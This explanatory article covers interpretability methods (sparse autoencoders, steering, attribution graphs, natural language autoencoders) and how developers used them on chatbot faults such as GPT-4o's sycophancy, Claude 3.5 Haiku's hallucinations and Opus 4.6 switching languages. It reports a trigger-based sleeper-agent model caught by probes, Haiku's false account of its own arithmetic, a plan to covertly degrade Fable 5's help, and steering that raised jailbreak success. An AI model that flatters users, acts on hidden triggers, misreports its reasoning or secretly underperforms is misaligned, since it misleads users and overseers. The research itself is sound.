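# Using interpretability to improve widely used AI chatbots

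## What a developer can see and change inside a chatbot

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model, whereas most testing looks only at the model's output. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini compute a very large set of numbers for every word they write. A developer can record those numbers, work out which ones cause a particular behaviour, and use what they learn to change a batch of training examples, a reward, a test, or the running model.

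Interpretability work exists because a large language model, the kind of program behind all three chatbots, contains no line of code for any particular behaviour. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but nobody designs the mechanisms that result. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built" (Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*). An engineer can search a faulty payroll program for the faulty instruction, but a chatbot that flatters its users has no such instruction to find, so developers have mostly adjusted the training and tested again. Looking inside the model gives them a second source of evidence, though it is harder to say how much this adds to testing.

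### How companies make a chatbot, and where they can repair it

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads an enormous amount of text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). The training process adjusts the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that define it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, lists the training data as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, with duplicates and unwanted material filtered out. After pretraining, the model can continue a piece of text but is not yet an assistant.

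Post-training turns the model into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two parts of this process. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the trained model behaves.

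When the company then deploys the model, it adds a system prompt, which is text that precedes every conversation. It often also adds classifiers, separate programs that detect forbidden subjects. For example, when Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

A fault can therefore have a repair in any of several places:

- **Training data.** The developer removes, corrects or adds examples and trains again.
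- **Reward.** The developer changes what reinforcement learning pays for. This also means more training.
- **Weights.** Both repairs above change the weights indirectly. A developer can also swap in an earlier set, or edit the weights that store a given fact.
- **Activations at run time.** The weights stay as they are, and the developer alters the numbers that the model computes while it is answering.
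- **A filter or instruction around the model.** A classifier or a new line in the system prompt takes effect within hours and leaves the model itself untouched.

OpenAI's sycophancy episode shows how far a developer can get without examining a model's internals. In late April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy,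 and the company went ahead. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on the Sunday after release and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the fault to the reward, and repaired it first by changing the prompt and then by replacing the model's weights. Its published diagnosis relies on what the company had changed in training and includes no measurement of the model's internals. Anthropic reports a similar order of events for Fable 5. The model's answers to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. Updates to the system prompt on claude.ai largely fixed the problem, while the company was still working on a training fix for later models. Developers use prompts for quick fixes like these. In both cases, it is still unclear exactly what training had put into the model, and internal evidence might help answer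 that.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

The language model behind a chatbot is a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. These lists contain thousands of numbers, and it helps to picture each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

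$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream after the previous layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention adds its output. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP then transforms the information at that one position. Because each part only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. An experimenter can also change the stream, and every later layer will receive the result.

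Most numbers in the list don't stand for one thing, since a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one its own direction, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Researchers still use the idea to define their basic unit, the feature, which is a direction in activation space that tends to stand for a recognisable concept. OpenAI's papers often call a feature a "latent".

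Nobody hands the developer a list of these directions. The commonest way to find them is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the gap between $\hat{x}$ and the true activation $x$ and the total amount of feature activity. The second penalty drives most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given token. The training objective doesn't refer to concepts, so people or other models label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

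In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company was selling at the time. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle layer's residual stream. The largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and their sum recovered at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

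The dictionary missed up to a third of the activity at that one layer. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the features were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million active features. Amodei counts over 30 million features found in this model and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Whether the count is 12 million or 30 million, failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

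Later tools also work from the model's activations. Attribution graphs show which features influenced which others as the model produced one output, and natural language autoencoders turn an activation into text. All of these tools require computation and staff time that changing a prompt does not.

### One activation in small numbers

Suppose that a model's activations had only three numbers, that the activation at some token is $(2, 1, 0)$, and that the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ stands for refusal. The direction has length 1, since $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. To find how strongly the feature is present, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up:

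$$2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0 = 2.0$$

This is the projection of the activation onto the feature. An SAE would use this projection to rewrite the activation as a sum of scaled features. If its dictionary also contained the direction $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, 2.0 times the first feature plus 1.0 times the second would equal $(2, 1, 0)$.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. The simplest kind consists of a direction and a threshold. Suppose the developer trains a probe on activations from refused and answered requests, and gets this same direction with a threshold of 1.5. The probe's reading is 2.0, which is above the threshold and so indicates a refusal. At another token, with activation $(0, 1, 3)$, the reading would be 0.8, which indicates no refusal. The large third number doesn't affect the reading, because components at right angles to the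 probe's direction add nothing to it.

Probes leave the model alone. Steering changes it, by adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs, and ablation replaces part of the activation with a neutral value, often zero:

| Operation | Calculation | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer, strength 3 | $(2, 1, 0) + 3 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ | $(3.8, 3.4, 0)$ | 5.0 |
| Ablate to zero | $(2, 1, 0) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ | $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ | 0 |
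| Ablate to an average of 0.5 | $(2, 1, 0) - 1.5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ | $(1.1, -0.2, 0)$ | 0.5 |

The later layers then run on the altered activation, and the developer checks whether the chatbot's answer changes. Ablating the first feature to zero left the second at exactly 1.0 because their directions are at right angles.

Real features are seldom so cleanly separated. Suppose a third feature, for flattery, lies along $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The original activation's projection onto this direction is 0.6. Steering towards refusal raises it to 2.04, an unintended change.

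### Golden Gate Claude

The public got to try a steered model in May 2024. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded strongly almost only to references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. For 24 hours, Anthropic let anyone on claude.ai talk to a version of the model with that feature turned up. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

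Anthropic explained that it had not used a system prompt to make the model pretend to be a bridge, and had not trained the model further. The weights were the same ones customers were already using. The demonstration convincingly showed that a named direction could control a commercial chatbot's behavior. It also made the chatbot worse at nearly everything, which was meant to be funny.

Two years later steering appeared in the plans for a live product, again to make a model less useful rather than to fix a fault. Willison's blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) pointed to a passage in the original system card for Fable 5. When users asked for help building frontier models, the most capable of their time, Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness by altering the prompt, by steering vectors or by a light form of fine-tuning, and users would not see that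 this had happened. Anthropic put the share of traffic affected at roughly 0.03 percent, Fortune (2026) reported, while critics objected that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask. Within two days Anthropic had replaced the scheme with a visible one, in which an Opus model takes over.

### A feature that correlates, a feature that causes, a change that helps

People who discuss features often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a feature is active when a behaviour occurs, that it causes the behaviour, and that acting on it improves the product without doing harm elsewhere.

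A probe provides only correlational evidence. It shows that information is present in the activation, but the model may not use that information. Barez and colleagues describe work on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when its prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2024. Researchers built a simple probe from a few generic questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Given one triggered prompt and one ordinary prompt, the probe ranked the triggered one higher over 99 percent of the time. A developer could use such a probe as an alarm, provided that it also works on real traffic, but not to find out why the model misbehaves.

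Steering and ablation are the standard evidence that a feature causes a behavior, but they are less reliable than they look. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined a published feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The feature tends to be active on names the model has no information about, and earlier researchers had found that steering with it made the model decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced this effect on 400 questions about unfamiliar films, songs, cities and players, where steering raised the share of declined answers from 33 to 79 percent.

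They then tested whether the model relies on the feature at the strengths it reaches on ordinary text. They set the feature near the top of its natural range, only at the last token of the name, and the share of declined answers rose by 1.5 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same edit at the far higher value that the published steering reaches raised the share by 12 points. Copying the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one reproduced only about 12 percent of the natural difference between the two questions, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

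The test has succeeded in other cases. Setting a refusal direction to a value typical of refused requests raised the refusal rate by 29 points. In a much smaller model, a set of 147 features that track singular and plural subjects accounted for about 95 percent of the natural difference in verb choice. The weak result for the unknown-name feature is therefore probably due to the feature itself rather than the test. However, an edit at one token can miss a computation spread over many tokens and layers, and other parts of the model can compensate for an edit and hide a real dependence.

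Saying that a feature "causes" a behaviour can mean that adjusting the feature can change the behaviour, or that the model uses the feature to produce the behaviour. Golden Gate Claude established the first. That is enough for a developer who plans to steer the live model. A developer who plans to rewrite training data because they think a feature explains a fault also needs to know that the model uses the feature to produce that fault, or the new data may target the wrong thing.

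The claim about the product is the easiest to get wrong without noticing. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) addressed a common complaint, that chatbots refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five steering methods on models of up to 8 billion weights, and all five reduced the unnecessary refusals. Fluency, general knowledge and school mathematics held up, and the models still refused openly harmful requests, so the methods passed the checks that most steering papers run. But when Goyal and Daumé put jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards, in front of the harmful requests, the steered models complied substantially more often than the unsteered ones, even where the method had explicitly protected proper refusals.

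The same pattern appeared in a second task. Steering made models follow a supplied document more faithfully when the document contradicted what they had learned in training, but also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

For now, the dependable way to find such side effects is to make the change and test for them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that similarity between directions, the kind of geometry used for the flattery feature above, predicts the outcome of steering poorly. Choosing a direction at right angles to everything that matters does not eliminate the interference either, according to those studies. Later layers do not treat the stream as a simple sum.

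### From a symptom to a tested repair

Researchers have described the process of observing and repairing a model in several ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into taking a network apart, describing what the parts do and checking those descriptions. This process stops at understanding the network, while the one in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes improving the model. Amodei compares the process to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again. For a chatbot already in use, the full process has five steps.

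1. **Notice a behaviour.** A user complains, a tester feels that something is off, or an automated audit flags a transcript. The description has to be precise enough that someone can count how often the thing happens.
2. **Form a hypothesis from the internals.** The developer compares activations on prompts that show the fault with activations on similar prompts that don't, and looks for features that differ.
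3. **Test it causally.** Steering or ablation should move the behaviour in the predicted direction, preferably at strengths that occur on ordinary text.
4. **Choose a repair.** It need not sit where the test did. A developer can establish the cause by steering and then fix the training data, leaving the live model's activations alone.
5. **Measure the result and its side effects.** This means the original fault, the behaviours close to it, and both again under hostile prompts.

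In April 2025, OpenAI took only the first, fourth and fifth of these steps and gave its users a better chatbot within days. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence by itself that interpretability helped. It helped only if the second and third steps led the developer to a repair they would otherwise have missed or found later.

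## Why Claude 3.5 Haiku makes up facts

Anthropic took the first three of these steps for hallucination, one of the best-known chatbot faults, in which the model states invented facts as if they were true. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, handled prompts ranging from rhyming couplets to medical questions. Their account of hallucination is among the most detailed explanations of a single behaviour in a commercial chatbot, though it doesn't include a fix.

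Pretraining encourages guessing, because a model that must predict the next word does better with a plausible word than with none. When the researchers gave Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued with pickleball. When they put the same question in a user's message, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. Post-training had evidently added something that suppresses such guesses, and the researchers wanted to find out what it was and why it sometimes fails.

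### Tracing a circuit

A sparse autoencoder can list the features present at one layer, but it doesn't show how they produce the features at the next. The MLPs perform much of this computation, and their individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get around this problem by building a "replacement model", a second model that imitates the first but is easier to read.

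Its main part is a cross-layer transcoder. Whereas an SAE rewrites an activation, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the output, so it stands in for a piece of computation. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a_{\ell'}$$

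where $a_{\ell'}$ lists how active the features at layer $\ell'$ are, and the learned matrix $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds what each of them adds at layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its predictions had a normalised error of 21.7 percent.

Errors of that size add up from layer to layer, so the researchers correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They record Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. They also add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token. The corrected model then produces exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but the corrections have no readable meaning.

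From the corrected model the researchers compute an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likely next tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

which is the source's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. With attention fixed and the MLPs replaced, these influences simply add. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, some of them negative, and the feature is active if the total passes a threshold.

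Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. A pruning algorithm removes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the nodes about tenfold and the edges about 500-fold, but loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. A researcher then labels the remaining nodes, which can number in the hundreds, and groups those that play the same role.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the result is still only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in Haiku itself and check whether later features and the final answer change as the graph predicts. They finish labeling and grouping the features before they measure the effects. For example, Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin, and the graph shows both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct shortcut.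 When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered Sacramento.

### A default of declining, and how familiar names switch it off

For the question about Michael Batkin, the researchers traced the features behind the first word of Haiku's apology. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a stronger group, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", pushed it towards the apology. The features in this second group are active in texts where an assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply.

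Surprisingly, much of the input to the "can't answer" features came directly from features that are active on almost any prompt in the form of a conversation. This implies that Haiku declines by default and answers only when something suppresses that default. Features for unfamiliar names also provided input, and they too seem to activate for any name unless something turns them off.

Haiku answers correctly when asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Features specific to Jordan activate more general features for known names and known answers, and these suppress the "can't answer" group. A standard attribution graph would have hidden this, because it includes only active features and the important ones here were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the team found them by comparing the Batkin and Jordan prompts and following any feature that was active on either. The method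 is less open-ended than it sounds, because somebody has to think of a suitable comparison first.

When the researchers then strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of basketball.

Those hallucinations were artificial. To study a natural one, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Haiku said it could not confidently name one.

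On the Batson question, none of the identified known-answer features were active. When the researchers activated them, Haiku invented a paper, and stronger activation increased the effect. On the Karpathy question, several of these features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they were suppressing the "can't answer" group. Turning these features down far enough made Haiku decline. The explanation is that Haiku recognised the name, which switched off the default, and then had to produce a title without having a reliable one.

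A sum with made-up numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that the "can't answer" features are active whenever their total input is above zero:

| Question about | From the chat format | From unfamiliar-name features | From known-name and known-answer features | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | +5 | +2 | 0 | +7 | Declines |
| Jordan | +5 | 0 | −9 | −4 | Answers correctly |
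| Karpathy | +5 | 0 | −6 | −1 | Invents a title |
| Karpathy, known features turned down | +5 | +1 | −2 | +4 | Declines |

Nothing in the table depends on whether Haiku can recall a sport or a paper. In the Jordan case, Haiku recognizes the name and can also recall the sport, so relying on the name's familiarity does no harm.

Not every test of this explanation came out as predicted. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline, and the changes that did work had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li's result for Gemma 2 2B is another reason for caution, since their unknown-name feature did almost nothing at natural strengths. The Haiku study also has evidence from features at their ordinary strengths, in the edges of its graphs, but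 those edges belong to the replacement model rather than Haiku itself.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), an earlier independent study, supports the general idea. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions for known and unknown names, and steering with them could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the directions also affected the chat model's refusals. Post-training therefore probably reused the base model's existing ability to recognize familiar names, which would explain why the check responds to names more than to facts. For Haiku itself, the evidence that the check misfires on familiar names comes mainly from the single Karpathy example. The misfire explains that answer well and plausibly explains others like it, but the Haiku study doesn't estimate what share of the model's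 hallucinations arise this way.

### Mental addition, and what the model says about it

Asking a chatbot why it gave a certain answer can't replace this analysis, because its explanation can be wrong. In a simple example from the same study, Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it wrongly said it had used the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

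The attribution graph contains no such procedure. It has two main parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, with a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 leading to one for sums ending in 5. Together they give the answer 95. The researchers also computed a graph for the longer conversation in which Haiku gave its explanation, and found the same features behind the 95.

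The results of intervention tests mostly fit this explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the path for rough sizes stayed mostly intact and Haiku confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, Haiku answered 91, but the same logic predicts 92.

Haiku dates citations with some of the same features it uses for addition, which would be hard to guess from its output. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Other features in the graph represented journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the founding, gives 1995. Replacing the 6-and-9 feature with one for adding two numbers ending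 in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the model's false account of its arithmetic to how it learns. It learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but it learns to add from training that rewards the right number, however the model arrives at it. There is therefore no reason for its explanation to match its method. Similarly, if a user asks Haiku why it credited Karpathy with the wrong paper, the reply will again be plausible text and may have nothing to do with known-name features.

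The graph is better evidence against Haiku's explanation of how it adds than it is for a complete theory of how it does. In a review of circuit research, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues note that other researchers have found signs that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show lookup features instead. A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs and still break up the geometry behind them. Each graph also records only one run on one prompt, so a graph of 36 + 59 doesn't directly show how the model adds other pairs of numbers.

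### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that their published examples are a biased sample, since they come from that quarter.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that the method captures only a fraction of Haiku's computation, even on short, simple prompts. Nobody has given a single percentage for how much a graph captures, and the more precise figures mostly concern a small 18-layer research model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran that model's replacement without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts. They had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text. In one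 sample graph for the small model, 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced through features back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes.

The graphs sometimes leave out the step that the researchers most need to see. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, Haiku refused it, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal. Attention patterns can also leave a gap, because the method holds them fixed. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph contained a feature that was active on the correct option but did not show how the model had identified it, because that step went through the attention patterns.

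This second gap may also affect the hallucination circuit. *Do I Know This Entity?* found that the directions it studied disrupt attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. If Haiku has a similar mechanism, the graphs would miss it, which might be one reason the switching experiments needed such large changes.

Interpreting the model's computation also takes human labour. Anthropic estimated a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, with follow-up tests taking longer. That is quick for a research project but slow for debugging a product whose conversations can run to thousands of words.

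Software now does some of the work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically, and *Risk and Refusal* (2026) builds on a pipeline by Patel and colleagues. That pipeline's groupings scored 93.4 percent on one test, compared with 66.6 percent for human groupings. Automatic grouping saves time when the graph contains the relevant mechanism, but it can't recover one that the transcoder missed.

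Haiku's weights are private, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. They have instead tried the method on small open models, using tools that Anthropic released in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025) or their own libraries. According to the review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their colleagues, this work reproduced many of the original findings, though the mechanisms in small models tended to be less interesting. Anthropic later used attribution graphs on a newer flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6.

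### The repair that the explanation suggests

If Haiku hallucinates because it treats a familiar name as a sign that it can answer, the obvious fix is to make it decline when it can't recall the particular fact, however famous the person is. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the circuits that detect whether an answer is available are separate from those that produce it, but they leave open how the model does this.

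Experiments on other models suggest that a check for whether a model will answer correctly is much harder to build than a check for whether it recognizes a name. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish language models about famous, obscure and invented athletes. In every model, a probe could tell the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly before the model had written a word. Yet under a strict standard, the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19. Separating true answers from false ones within the famous group was far harder using activations, and no measure did so reliably across all four models.

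The Polish models also had the familiarity signal but made almost no use of it. Brzezinka found two refusals in 2,520 answers about athletes, though two thirds of the answers were about people who were obscure or did not exist. Evidently, not every chat model acquires Haiku's default of declining to answer.

A developer could try to apply the repair while the model is running, by steering it towards refusal when a probe indicates that it lacks the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested the steering part of this idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Pushing the model's activations towards refusal made most of its wrong answers begin like a refusal, but only about a third became complete refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its activations, worked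 just as well. The steering direction seems to control how a reply begins and to have little to do with what the model knows.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that if a model answers only when a name is familiar enough, it will decline more questions about obscure people and places, including some it could have answered correctly. Such a filter would also do little to prevent the Karpathy error, because the name was already familiar. A stricter threshold might catch that error, since the known-name features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, but it would also block correct answers about people who are similarly famous.

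Kazei points out that during Llama 3's post-training, Meta looked for factual questions that the model answered confidently and wrongly, then generated refusals as training data. This targets missing facts directly, whether or not the model recognizes the name in the question. Kazei also found that a small Llama 3 model has a stronger internal signal of whether its answer will be correct than comparable Qwen and Gemma models, whose published reports describe no such training. On two standard sets of trivia questions, a probe on the Llama model beat predictions from the question's wording by 21 to 25 percentage points. The extra training may not be the cause, since the comparison covers only three model families that differ in many other ways.

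Meta published its method in 2024, before the Haiku study, and chose the questions by testing the model's answers. No developer appears to have published a fix for a production chatbot that started from the known-name circuit, although some researchers have since trained models against hallucination using signals from the models' activations. The circuit could still help a developer decide to collect examples about little-known facts about famous people, where a familiar name is most likely to switch off the model's default of declining to answer. An ordinary training experiment could test whether such examples reduce hallucination more than Meta's simpler search for confident mistakes.

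## Why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English users in Russian

The Haiku study explained a fault but didn't lead to a repair. In a later investigation, Anthropic traced a fault in Claude Opus 4.6, its flagship model of early 2026, from the model's activations back to the training examples that had probably caused it. During testing, early versions of the model sometimes answered in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish when the prompt was entirely in English and didn't ask for another language.

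In an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, someone awake at 3 a.m. writes, "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka", and adds that they feel like dying. An early version of the model replied in Russian, which many people who write in English can't read.

The model's activations pointed to Russian several words before the mention of vodka, the obvious explanation for the switch, according to a new tool that turns activations into English text. The system card calls this tool an "activation oracle", but Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* uses that name for a model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation. The new tool describes the activation without being asked a question. Its developers, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, later published it as the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders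 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

### Describing an activation in words

An NLA describes activations in plain English, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a dictionary of features that somebody has to label. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. If the second activation is close to the first, the description must have carried much of the information in the first, so nobody needs to know the right description in advance.

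Both models begin as copies of the chatbot under study, called the target. The target's weights stay fixed. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from the residual stream about two thirds of the way through the layers and scaled each to length 1.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to write four or five snippets of text describing a vector. At one position in this prompt, the researchers replace the token's usual starting vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time, like any chatbot. Its input doesn't include the conversation that the activation came from.

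The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study. Its input is the description, placed inside another fixed prompt. A learned matrix and constant then convert its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Unmodified copies of the target can't do this, because a verbalizer writes nonsense when it is first given a mid-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, a round of supervised fine-tuning on summaries. They cut off passages at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One passage about Korean history ended partway through the title of the *Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*. Its summary mentioned the chronicle's formal style, the sequence of political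 events and the need to complete the title. The verbalizer learned to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

Opus 4.5 was given the text but not the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what the target might be processing. The warm start may pass on any mistaken assumptions behind those guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

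### Training the two models together

After the warm start, the researchers train both models to reduce the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $z$ is a description of it sampled from the verbalizer ($AV$), and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$. The loss is the squared distance between $h$ and $AR(z)$, averaged over many activations and descriptions. About 95 percent of the text used to produce the activations resembles pretraining data, and the rest comes from the post-training of earlier Claude models.

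The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always returning the average activation $\bar{h}$, regardless of the description. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than this average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

Suppose there are only two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns $(0.8, 0.3)$ for the first and $(0.3, 0.8)$ for the second, each squared error is $0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13$, and the FVE is $1 - 0.13/0.5 = 0.74$.

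The two models need different kinds of training. For the reconstructor it is ordinary regression. The description is the input, the original activation is the correct answer, and each step adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its weights affect the error only through the words it happens to sample, and a word can't change by a small amount. The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

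$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

In the version for open models, the verbalizer samples a group of descriptions for the same activation. If one description of $(1, 0)$ leads to the estimate $(0.8, 0.3)$ and another leads to $(0.6, 0.6)$, their rewards are −0.13 and −0.52. The update makes descriptions like the first one more likely. Both models take one step on every batch of activations, and the verbalizer's step treats the current reconstructor, which is used to score the descriptions, as fixed.

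The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. When the researchers skipped the warm start in early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE rose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that, in the final method, the training also penalises the verbalizer for moving too far from how it wrote after the warm start. This penalty keeps the text fluent but can't make it accurate.

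The warm start alone typically brings the FVE to 0.3 to 0.4. After that, each doubling of the number of training steps raises it by about the same amount. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

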